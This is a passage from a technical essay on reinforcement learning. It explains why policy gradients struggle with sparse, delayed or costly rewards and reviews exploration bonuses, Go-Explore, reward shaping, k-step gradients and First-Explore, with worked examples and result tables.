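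One example is a lock with 20 binary choices that gives a reward of 1 if they are all right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random opens it once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and after a million attempts it still has a 39% chance of never having succeeded. REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies each update by the return, so a failed attempt leaves the policy unchanged. With a step size of 1, the first success raises the probability of each right choice from 50% to 73%, and the chance of opening the lock from one in a million to about one in 530, so nearly all the training time passes before that first success.

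Suppose an agent picks one of two doors, makes 1,000 moves that don't affect the result, and then wins if it picked the right door. A random agent wins half its games, so the reward isn't sparse. But each win makes the agent more likely to repeat all 1,000 moves, as well as its choice of door.

### A gradient too small to follow

An exact gradient averages over all possible episodes, including the successful ones, so the agent can learn without waiting for a first success. But on the 20-choice lock, the gradient for each right choice starts at about 0.0000005. I calculated by hand that, with a step size of 1, the agent would reach 90% accuracy per choice after about 120,000 steps. With 30 choices, it would need almost 80 million steps.

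Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chain of $H+2$ states. Each state has four actions, one of which leads towards the far end, where the agent can earn 1 per step. The parameters are the action probabilities themselves, so the softmax formula plays no part in the result. If the agent gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is at most

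$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4}.$$

The theorem bounds the gradient only when $H$ is above about 560. At $H=600$, the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, while the discounted return is at least 75 below the best possible. In longer chains the higher derivatives are also tiny, so using curvature to escape flat regions would not help. The gradient can be this small even with an ordinary starting policy, because with four actions every policy gives some action a probability of a quarter or less in each state, and in the worst case that action is the right one.

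*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves a similar result without the chain. If the gradient of the log-probability is bounded, the policy gradient of any stochastic policy goes to zero as rewards become sparser.

The chain result is consistent with gradient domination, because the ratio of state visits in that inequality is at least of order $4^H$ here. The task is hard for methods that rely on the size of the gradient to direct the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that E³ and RMAX, two older algorithms that plan routes to parts of a task they have not tried enough, need only a polynomial number of samples in the length of the chain.

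### Noise that grows with the delay

Suppose each of the $T$ steps after the choice of door adds a random reward of +1 or −1, and the right door adds 1 at the end. If the agent picks doors at random and the baseline is the average return, the true gradient for the right door's logit is 0.25. The later rewards give each episode's estimate a variance of $T/4$. The standard error of the averaged estimate falls to half the true gradient after $16T$ episodes, which is 1,600 episodes for a delay of 100 steps and 16,000 for 1,000 steps. If the agent also makes a choice at every step, later rewards add noise to the gradient estimates for all these choices, and the variance of the whole update grows roughly as $T^2$.

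Discounting limits this noise. With $\gamma=0.99$, the variance levels off after a few hundred steps. If the payoff comes right after the door and 1,000 noisy steps follow, the agent needs about 800 episodes instead of 16,000. But if the payoff comes after those steps, discounting shrinks it by a factor of about 23,000, and the agent needs about 400 billion episodes. Discounting can also change which strategy is best, because at $\gamma=0.99$ a reward of 1 that is 69 or more steps away has a discounted value below 0.5.

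Many systems also learn a critic, which is an estimate $V(s)$ of the average return from each state. They then calculate how much better each step turned out than the critic predicted:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Generalised advantage estimation, a common way to use these residuals, sums them with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ on the residual $k$ steps later. Setting $\lambda=0$ keeps only the current residual, which has little noise but passes on any error in the critic. Setting $\lambda=1$ uses the critic only as a baseline but brings back all the noise. With the common values $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a residual 100 steps later has a weight of 0.2%. An early action therefore gets most of its credit for a late reward through the critic, which must first learn high values for the states in between.

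Critics may not learn to predict sparse, delayed rewards well. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2020) found that the value estimators learned by deep policy-gradient methods did not fit the true value function, and that the gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient. The systems it tested are older, but a critic that misses a brief, rare reward can't credit the earlier actions that led to it.

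### A discounted update that need not be a gradient

In the policy gradient for a discounted return, the discount appears twice:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount inside $Q$ shrinks rewards according to how long after the action they come. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the whole update for actions late in the episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, it gives step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first step. Most implementations drop this outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all eight omitted it, though only one of the papers pointed this out.

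They prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes two decisions and earns 1 only if it chooses action 1 both times. Let $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ be the probabilities of doing so, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Without the outer factor, the updates for the two parameters are

$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

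If these were the slopes of a smooth function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. But the two derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive everywhere when $\gamma<1$.

In this example the agent learns the right actions despite the missing objective, because both updates are positive. When every state has its own parameters, dropping the outer factor changes how fast each logit moves but not its direction. Problems arise when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

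In a second example, Nota and Thomas use a single parameter for the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in every state. At the first decision, the reward is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. At the second, action 1 gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing action 1 is best. With $\gamma=0$, the correct discounted gradient includes only the first decision and increases $p$. The undiscounted gradient also increases $p$. The common update includes both decisions but only their immediate rewards, which contribute $2p(1-p)$ and $-4p(1-p)$, so $p$ falls to zero. The agent ends up with the worst possible policy under both objectives, with a total reward of −99 instead of 99.

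The example depends on an extremely low discount factor. By a hand calculation, this update would favour action 1 at any $\gamma$ above 0.01. Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks produce similar failures at $\gamma=0.99$. A revision of October 2026 corrects some of the mathematics but keeps the main result. The proof covers the plain update with exact action values, so it doesn't carry over directly to PPO or natural policy gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which seems a fair description of how people use it. The update often works well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

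### Looking more than one step ahead

Even the correct gradient may contain no signal from a strategy that produces reward only after several coordinated changes, because $Q(s,a)$ measures the effect of changing only one action. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) attributes this limitation to the policy drawing a fresh random action at each step. If the agent shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ to a new action, episodes that use it twice have a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$, so they contribute nothing to the derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$.

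Their main example has two states, left and right. Switching states gives a reward of −2, staying on the left gives −1 per step, and staying on the right gives 0. The agent can't tell the states apart, so its policy is a single probability of choosing "right". With $\gamma=0.8$ and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the average discounted return is −1.2 for always choosing "right" and −5.4 for always choosing "left".

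Yet always choosing "left" is a local optimum. From the left state, this policy incurs a total penalty of 5. If the agent tries "right" once and then goes back to its policy, it incurs a penalty of 2 for crossing and another 2 for returning. The total rises to 6.8 because the agent doesn't stay on the right long enough to benefit.

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is a $k$-step policy gradient, which treats the policy as a probability distribution over complete deterministic policies. The agent draws one, follows it for $k$ steps, and draws again. The action value becomes the cost of following the drawn policy for $k$ steps and then returning to the current distribution. In the two-state example, the bad local optimum disappears at $k=3$.

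If $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, then at any stationary point the average cost of the deterministic policies in the distribution exceeds that of the best one by at most

$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}.$$

Gradient descent with exact gradients reaches this bound, plus an error that shrinks like $1/T$ after $T$ updates. The bound is loose. In the two-state example it rules out the bad solution only when $k$ is at least 14, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it falls to 1% of the largest possible difference in cost only when $k$ reaches about 600.

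Unlike the convergence theorems for softmax policies, the result doesn't require a positive probability of starting in every state. DeWeese and Qu show why this matters with a row of seven squares, where the agent can see its position and always starts on square 4. The reward per step is 1 on square 1, 20 on square 7, and −3 on squares 5 and 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted return is 7.29 for going left and 140.67 for going right. An agent that always goes left is at a stationary point, because no single change of action improves its return. With $k=6$, the gradient favors going right.

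The 20-choice lock has about a million deterministic policies, so an agent that draws them at random still finds the right one about once in a million draws. DeWeese and Qu recommend estimating policy values from short runs rather than calculating every one. They tested the method only on small examples and leave tasks with unknown rewards and dynamics to future work. So the $k$-step gradient can move the policy toward a route once the agent has something to compare it with, but it doesn't find the route in a large task.

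### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

The usual way to find sparse rewards is to add a reward for exploring. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. The player has to move between rooms and collect objects such as keys, but gets a reward only for finding an object or reaching an exit. Random variation in the agent's actions almost never produces the sequence needed to earn a reward.

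A count bonus gives the agent a larger reward for states it has rarely visited, for instance in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ after $N(s)$ visits. Counting is of little use when almost every screen is new, so other methods use prediction error. In random network distillation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, one neural network has fixed random weights and a second learns to predict its output. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. PPO with this bonus scored above the average human player on *Montezuma's Revenge* and sometimes finished the first level.

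These bonuses help only if the states show some progress. If a wrong choice visibly ends an attempt on the 20-choice lock, there are only 20 unfinished positions, and a bonus for unfamiliar ones leads the agent forward. If the lock gives no sign of a mistake until the end, novelty doesn't show which choices are right. Even remembering every sequence already tried would only halve the expected number of attempts.

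According to Cho and Tran, a badly scaled or changing bonus can also overwhelm the task reward, so the agent may fail to detect that it has completed the task. A common alternative is to train a set of exploratory skills first and let the agent choose among them. This keeps the task reward separate but limits fine control, a serious drawback if the best strategy has to be precise.

Intrinsic reward policy optimization (IRPO) makes several copies of a base policy. Each copy takes a few gradient steps to increase its own exploration bonus, and the agent then measures how much task reward the copies earn. IRPO calculates how a change to the base policy would have changed the updated copies, and adjusts the base so that the copies earn more. It uses the best copy as the final policy.

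Cho and Tran illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which the task's optimum is at $(0,0)$ and the bonus is highest at $(0,-2)$. With five exploratory steps and a step size of 0.1, the final base policy is at about $(0,4.1)$, by a hand calculation. This policy is poor by itself, but five steps towards the bonus move it exactly to the optimum.

In experiments, IRPO outperformed other exploration methods on both discrete and continuous sparse-reward tasks. It reached the best policy in the discrete tasks and came close to it in the continuous ones. The theory guarantees the optimum only if some base policy can reach it in the allotted number of exploratory steps. More bonuses make this more likely but require more data. If none of the copies finds the reward, the estimated gradient is still zero.

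It is also unclear whether common bonuses reward the right kind of exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well its experience could replace the experience that other policies would have gathered. They construct a simple environment where, for each of the count, prediction-error, information-gain and empowerment bonuses, some policy earns the maximum even though another would be at least as informative in every respect and more informative in some. (Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over its future states.) This example shows that maximising a bonus does not guarantee good exploration, but it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs. The paper also gives conditions under which existing bonuses do lead to the best exploration.

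### Returning to promising states

Even with a good bonus, an agent has to get back to the furthest states it has reached before it can explore further, and it may make a mistake on the way. Go-Explore, which Uber researchers introduced in 2019, avoids this by storing the states it has reached. It picks a promising one, restores the simulator to that state, and explores from there. On a 20-choice lock with visible progress, an agent that always returned to its furthest position would need two tries per choice on average, or about 40 in total instead of a million. Go-Explore scored far higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* than earlier methods.

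This search produces a list of actions that worked once. Replaying the list may fail if the game has any randomness, so Go-Explore has a second stage that trains a policy to repeat the result under random disturbances.

Human demonstrations can replace the search. The simplest approach is to train the agent to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. If the agent then makes each choice with 90% accuracy, it opens the lock and receives the payoff in about 12% of attempts. Pretraining can give language models a similar head start.

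Another approach uses a demonstration only to choose where episodes begin. The agent starts just before the reward, learns the last step, and then starts a little earlier. OpenAI researchers used this method in 2018 to train an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single human demonstration. The agent maximised the game score and did not have to copy the demonstrator, so it could improve on the demonstration. Like Go-Explore's first version, the method needs a simulator that can start from any stored state.

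### Moving the reward closer to the action

More exploration helps little if the agent already sees the payoff but can't tell which action earned it. RUDDER, a method from 2018, trains a second network to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the new reward. In the game with two doors, the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1 when the agent picks the right door, so the agent is rewarded then, before the noisy steps begin. The new rewards add up to the original return, which leaves the best policy unchanged. On Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO helped most where rewards were delayed. But the second network has to learn from episodes that contain the payoff, so it can't help with a lock the agent has never opened.

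Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards by hand. Aubret and colleagues warn that this usually takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. For example, a robot that earns a reward for every step towards its goal, with no penalty for stepping back, can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a condition that prevents such errors. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, everything in between cancels:

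$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains an advantage over another. On the lock, the agent might earn 0.05 for each right choice but would lose it all at the end of the attempt.

Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. Even with a perfect potential, the gradient in the chain of Agarwal and colleagues would be just as small. With complete sampled returns, shaping has the same effect as a state-dependent baseline. It does more for an agent with a critic, where it is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to the critic's estimates. If $\lambda$ is below 1, such an agent can get a useful signal from each right choice before it has ever opened the lock, but only because its update is a biased estimate of the true gradient.

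### Whether the agent keeps the payoff it has found

As in the ten-choice task, an agent that has found the payoff may still switch to a safe option. If the alternative to the 20-choice lock is a safe reward of 0.5, the policy gradient favours the lock only when the agent's accuracy per choice is above 96.6%.

| Method | Can lead to the first success | Makes the lock more attractive than the safe option |
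|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | yes, if states show progress | only while the bonus lasts |
| IRPO | yes, if a copy reaches the reward | not directly |
| Go-Explore's search | yes, if states show progress | no |
| Imitation | yes | only if accuracy exceeds 96.6% |
| Start-state curriculum | yes | yes, by raising accuracy first |
| RUDDER | no | no, but reduces noise |
| Potential-based shaping | sometimes, through the critic | no |
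| Lasting reward for each right choice | yes | yes, but may change the best strategy |
| $k$-step policy gradient | not in a large task | yes |

Imitation is the clearest case in which an agent finds the payoff but doesn't settle on it. At 90% accuracy the agent regularly receives a reward of 1, but trying the lock earns only 0.12 on average, so it learns to prefer the safe option. A novelty bonus may keep it at the lock for a while, but it will stay only if its accuracy passes 96.6% before the bonus fades.

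With a start-state curriculum, the agent practises the lock first, starting near the end, and meets the safe option only once its accuracy is high. Go-Explore's second stage can do the same by training the agent to carry out the route reliably. Neither method helps an agent whose errors are permanent.

The $k$-step gradient instead removes the errors from the comparison. If the agent follows one deterministic policy for the whole attempt, the correct policy earns 1 and the safe one earns 0.5, so exact gradients favour the lock from the start.

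A lasting bonus for each right choice can also keep the agent at the lock. An agent that chooses at random makes about one right choice before its first mistake, so a bonus slightly above 0.5 per right choice is enough to make the lock more attractive than the safe option. But the bonus would have the same effect if the lock really paid only 0.4, so the designer has to know in advance which strategy is better.

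## Whether agents pay a cost now for a larger payoff later

When an agent fails to open the lock, it misses out only on the safe reward it could have had instead. Other strategies begin with an actual loss. A company pays for a factory years before it sells anything, and an agent in an unfamiliar maze may have to fall into traps to learn where they are. The agent takes the loss immediately on every attempt, but the payoff comes later and only if it gets everything else right.

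### When an investment is worth making

Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 3 after 100 steps, provided that the agent follows through in between. Declining gives 0. If the agent follows through with probability $f$, investing is worth

$$-1+3\gamma^{100}f.$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Present value of the payoff | Follow-through needed | Accuracy per step, if all 100 must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
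| 1 | 3.00 | 33% | 98.9% |
| 0.995 | 1.82 | 55% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.098 | 91% | 99.91% |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | never worth it | never worth it |

Small changes in the discount factor can determine whether investing is worthwhile. At 0.99, investing produces a net gain only if the agent follows through more than 91% of the time, and at 0.98 it produces a net loss even if the agent always follows through.

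An agent that declines at a discount factor of 0.98 is therefore maximising its objective correctly. The designer may have wanted it to invest, since the undiscounted profit is 2, but better optimisation would only make it decline more reliably. To get the agent to invest, the designer has to change the discount factor. Declining is also correct at 0.99 if the agent unavoidably slips once in 500 steps, because it then follows through only 82% of the time. At 0.99, declining is a mistake only if the agent could learn to follow through more than 91% of the time.

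The policy gradient does not distinguish between these cases. At $\gamma=0.99$, it makes the agent invest less often until $f$ passes 91%, and investing less slows the agent's learning to follow through. The same problem occurs in the ten-choice task, but the margin is smaller here. An agent that follows through half the time loses 0.45 on each investment, while one that always follows through gains less than 0.1.

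### A small charge on the way to the treasure

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a test called Deep Sea, in which an agent must accept a long sequence of small penalties to reach a larger reward. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N\times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and moves left carry none. An agent that goes right every time receives a reward of 1, for a total of 0.99 after penalties. An agent that chooses at random reaches that reward with probability $2^{-N}$.

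The small charge for going right can determine the direction of the gradient. For an agent with a uniform policy, going right on the first step incurs a charge of $0.01/N$ and raises the expected treasure by $2^{-(N-1)}$. With $N=10$, the gain is about twice the charge. From $N=12$ upwards the charge is larger than the gain, and at $N=20$ it is about 260 times larger. By a hand calculation, the exact gradient at $N=20$ pushes the agent left on the first nine squares of the correct route and right on the last eleven, but the agent hardly ever reaches those eleven.

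Osband and colleagues ran three agents for 10,000 episodes on grids of size 10 to 50. One was A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic. The others were DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and Bootstrapped DQN, which adds a more deliberate form of exploration. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty for moving right, because the test combines a sparse reward with a misleading one. At $N=20$, a uniform policy has about a 1% chance of finding the treasure in 10,000 episodes even without the penalty, so sparsity alone would be enough to stop A2C on the larger grids.

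### Paying for information several steps away

Bootstrapped DQN adds deep exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses this term for exploration that considers what an action makes it possible to learn later. An agent that explores deeply may accept a series of losses to get information that arrives only at the end. Randomly varying single actions does not achieve this, because it ignores how uncertain the agent is about each action. The agent keeps retrying actions it already knows are bad, and it may abandon a promising route halfway.

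Their alternative is to draw a complete value function at random from those that fit the data so far, and to choose the actions with the highest value under it. If that function assigns a high value to the unexplored corner, every move towards it looks worthwhile, including moves that reduce reward in the short term. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this with several value estimates, each trained on a different resampling of the agent's experience.

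*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives an example that shows why the agent has to stick to its guess. An agent walks along a chain of $L$ states. In each one it can leave without penalty or take a small penalty to move on. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent finds out which only by getting there. It makes sense either to leave immediately or to go all the way, because going partway incurs penalties and reveals nothing.

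Soft Q-learning, which is Q-learning with an entropy bonus, leaves or moves on with equal probability in every state, so it needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes to reach the end. Thompson sampling picks one of the two possible worlds at the start of each episode and acts as if it were the true one until the episode ends. It reaches the end half the time, so it takes two episodes on average.

Tarbouriech and colleagues propose VAPOR, a method that approximates the probability that each action lies on the optimal route, given what the agent has seen. On the chain, VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode. They also derive a version that uses policy-gradient techniques, and report that its separate exploration settings for each state and action helped on Deep Sea and Atari games. So policy gradients can work with deep exploration, but the independent randomness of an ordinary softmax policy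 does not produce it.

### A penalty that stops exploration

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares a task called MysteryPath with and without a cost, to isolate the cost's effect. In this task, an invisible path leads across a grid from the start to a visible goal. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and goes back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error within 128 steps and remember the parts it has already found.

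In the basic version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In the penalty version, each fall also subtracts 1/128 from the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 20 million steps, using five kinds of neural memory and a control without memory, and ran every combination with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the evaluations.

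| Type of memory | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The penalty reduced success to zero for every architecture. The agents stopped falling, but they used up all 128 steps without reaching the goal. Their policies stayed high in entropy instead of becoming deterministic, because the agents kept moving at random among squares they had learned carried no penalty. An entropy bonus already rewards this random movement, so a stronger one might not have helped.

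A real agent has to discover the path by falling. Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the optimum as unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall, but this is true only of an agent that already knows the path. Exploring is still clearly worthwhile for an agent with a good memory. With either bonus, the GatedDeltaNet agent fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and reached the goal more than half the time.

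The case is less clear for agents with weaker memories. The GRU agent with E3B fell 14 times per episode, for a penalty of 0.11, and succeeded only 17% of the time, so it gained very little by exploring. The agent without memory almost never succeeded and was better off standing still. The row of zeros in the table therefore includes both agents that should have explored and at least one that was right not to explore.

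### How the bonuses restored success

Both bonuses reward the agent for novelty within an episode. E3B converts each observation $o_t$ into a list of features $\phi(o_t)$ and pays

$$b_t=\phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\phi(o_t),\qquad C_t=\sum_{i\le t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix. If the features did nothing but identify the square the agent is on, the bonus would be $1/(N+\lambda)$ after $N$ earlier visits in the episode. NovelD pays only the first time the agent sees an observation in an episode, and only if it is more novel than the previous one. It measures novelty by the prediction error of random network distillation, described in the previous section.

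Both bonuses brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to 0.55–0.60, about the level they reach with a bonus and no penalty. The other agents recovered much less because they forget the path after finding it. Roughly tripling the bonus reduced success to zero in a short test without the penalty, with one seed per architecture.

Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the bonuses do more than outweigh the penalty. E3B's bonus averages 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet both work equally well for GatedDeltaNet. This is some evidence for their claim, but NovelD concentrates its bonus on a few steps, so its bonus for reaching a new square may still exceed the penalty.

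They also explain the freeze as a sampling failure, because agents in the penalty version never reached the goal without a bonus, while agents with a bonus first reached it within a few thousand steps. But some of those first successes came after only 300 to 450 steps. The bonus cannot have caused these, because PPO collected 512 steps in each of 16 parallel environments before its first update. The difference in final success rates is much better evidence.

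Two other versions of the task suggest that what the immediate reward encourages matters more than how often it arrives. In one, the agent earned a tiny reward, at most 0.16 in total, for returning to squares it had already visited. Without a bonus, the success rate of agents with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. In the other, the agent earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, and RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached success rates of 0.75 and 0.67 without a bonus.

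### Why the same kind of penalty did little harm elsewhere

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MemoryS13, where the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the matching object at a junction. In the penalty version, every action except doing nothing reduces the reward by 1/845. Performance did not collapse in this comparison. Without a bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents stayed at about 0.50, the score expected from guessing. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but both drops are small compared with the variation between seeds.

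The paper's explanation is that MemoryS13 has no state where the agent can stay at zero cost. But the paper's appendix describes the free action as a "zero-cost sanctuary", so the agent could have stood still in MemoryS13 too.

A better explanation is probably that walking to the junction increases the agent's average return even before it has learned anything about the object. A guess at the junction is worth 0.5 on average, so ignoring the discount, an agent that gets there in fewer than about 420 penalized actions has a positive average return, and the grid is only 13 squares wide. The agent can therefore learn to walk to the junction first and to remember the object later, and each stage increases its reward. On MysteryPath, an agent that remembers half the path gets no reward and is penalized for every fall.

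### Agents that learn not to explore

Norman and Clune (2023) make the same distinction in general terms in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, a paper on meta-reinforcement learning. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent spends several episodes in each environment and remembers earlier episodes. Most such methods train a single policy to maximise the total reward over all the episodes.

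According to Norman and Clune, agents fail to learn to give up reward now for more later when two conditions both hold. The best strategy requires exploration that sacrifices immediate reward, and that exploration increases later reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it has learned. An untrained agent cannot do that yet, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training therefore teaches it to stop exploring, which leaves it with no information to practise using.

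The paper compares First-Explore with three standard methods. RL² trains a network with memory using ordinary reinforcement learning, VariBAD adds a learned estimate of which environment the agent is in, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a fixed arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
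| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

The bandit has one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give 0 on average, but some give much more. The agent gets 100 pulls. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the 0.5 arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. First-Explore explored for about ten pulls and then switched to the best arm it had found. Its total reward was slightly higher than those of two algorithms designed for bandits, UCB-1 (116.8) and Thompson sampling (123.3). Norman and Clune left out VariBAD and HyperX because both did badly even on an easier version.

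If an agent explored as well as First-Explore but then picked its best arm only a fraction $f$ of the time, and otherwise picked arms whose average reward is 0, its reward would be roughly $127.7f$. It would need $f$ above roughly 39% to do better than with the fixed arm, and an untrained agent is far below that.

In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a grid and observes only its own coordinates. Hidden locations give rewards between −4 and 2, with an average of −1. A third of these rewards are positive, and those average 1, so the agent has to return to the good locations in more than three later episodes to gain more than it lost by exploring. RL² and VariBAD learned to move very little. HyperX moved more, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it failed to use what it found.

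In Ray Maze, the agent navigates using 15 distance measurements. Each maze has three visible reward locations, and only the first one the agent enters in an episode counts. Each location gives a reward of 1 with 30% probability and -1 otherwise. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly zero in all five runs. First-Explore earned 0.47, compared with an upper bound of 0.64.

Norman and Clune also changed the first two tasks so that exploring no longer meant losing reward early on. They lowered the fixed arm's reward to 0 in the bandit and made all the hidden rewards positive in the treasure rooms. RL² then did well on the bandit, and all three standard methods did reasonably well in the treasure rooms. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the tasks otherwise stayed the same.

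### Separating exploration from exploitation

First-Explore trains two policies that share most of a neural network. It trains the exploit policy to maximize reward in one episode, given what earlier exploration has revealed. It trains the explore policy based on how well the exploit policy does in the next episode, not on the explore policy's own reward. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

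In terms of the investment, this removes the loss of 1 from the explore policy's objective. The explore policy is therefore not trained to stop exploring while the exploit policy is still bad, so the exploit policy keeps getting information to practise on. Norman and Clune count the loss only at the end, when they choose how long to explore. By then the exploit policy can use the information, so the comparison between exploration lengths is fair.

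First-Explore also uses a different training method, so the scores don't reflect this separation alone. Each policy learns to imitate its own good episodes. An exploit episode is good if it at least matches the best so far, and an explore episode is good if the exploit episode after it beats all the earlier ones. This resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a good episode and 0 otherwise, but Norman and Clune did not test the two policies with PPO. First-Explore also did better than the standard methods when exploring was free, so some of its advantage must come from elsewhere.

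A more basic limitation is that training rewards an exploration episode only for what it contributes to the next exploit episode, so the agent does not learn to explore in order to explore better later. The method could still fail on a task that needs several uninformative steps before the first useful discovery. An explore policy that ignores losses may also be dangerous outside a simulator. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that damages the kitchen while trying a new recipe.

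The novelty bonuses in E3B and NovelD solved the problem on MysteryPath, but HyperX shows that such a bonus does not always work. One possible reason is that HyperX's bonus fades before the agent has learned to use its discoveries, but the tasks and training methods differ too much to be sure.

### A climate policy that pays off late

The same pattern appears in a less artificial setting. In the master's thesis *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained agents on a simple model of the climate and the economy. Each year the agent can halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both, or do neither. The reward is higher the further the world is from dangerous limits on carbon and on economic output. The agent succeeds if it reaches a future in which renewables supply all energy.

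Wolf then added a penalty for intervening. Using one measure halved the reward for that year, and using both cut it to a quarter. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in success, averaged over three seeds.

| Agent | Without the cost | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 49% |
| DQN with several refinements | 65% | 57% |
| A2C | 12% | 0% |
| PPO | 60% | 0% |

A2C and PPO learned to do nothing in every year. PPO's result is more informative, because A2C had struggled even without a penalty for intervening. The two DQN agents intervened early and then stopped, and the economy reached the goal without further intervention. They earned far more reward than an agent earns by letting the world stagnate, so PPO's policy of doing nothing was probably suboptimal.

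Wolf conjectures that the two policy-gradient agents explored too little because their entropy bonuses were small, with weights of 0.0017 for A2C and 0.00014 for PPO, and so never learned how small the yearly saving was compared with the later reward. Wolf did not test this with larger bonuses. The weights were tuned on the version without the cost, where less entropy was associated with higher rewards, and Wolf did not retune them.

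The agents also differ in how they value an investment. As in the cliff-walking example, Q-learning leaves the agent's later mistakes out of its estimates, so DQN can assign a high value to a good investment before the agent reliably follows through. DQN also reuses old experience, so it can learn many times from one lucky episode. Either difference could explain the results without any difference in exploration. Neither helps if the agent never reaches the payoff, which is why DQN still fails on Deep Sea.

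### When the payoff depends on a partner

In the investment example, the gradient becomes weak but never discourages the agent from following through. If a different agent has to follow through, the gradient can discourage both agents.

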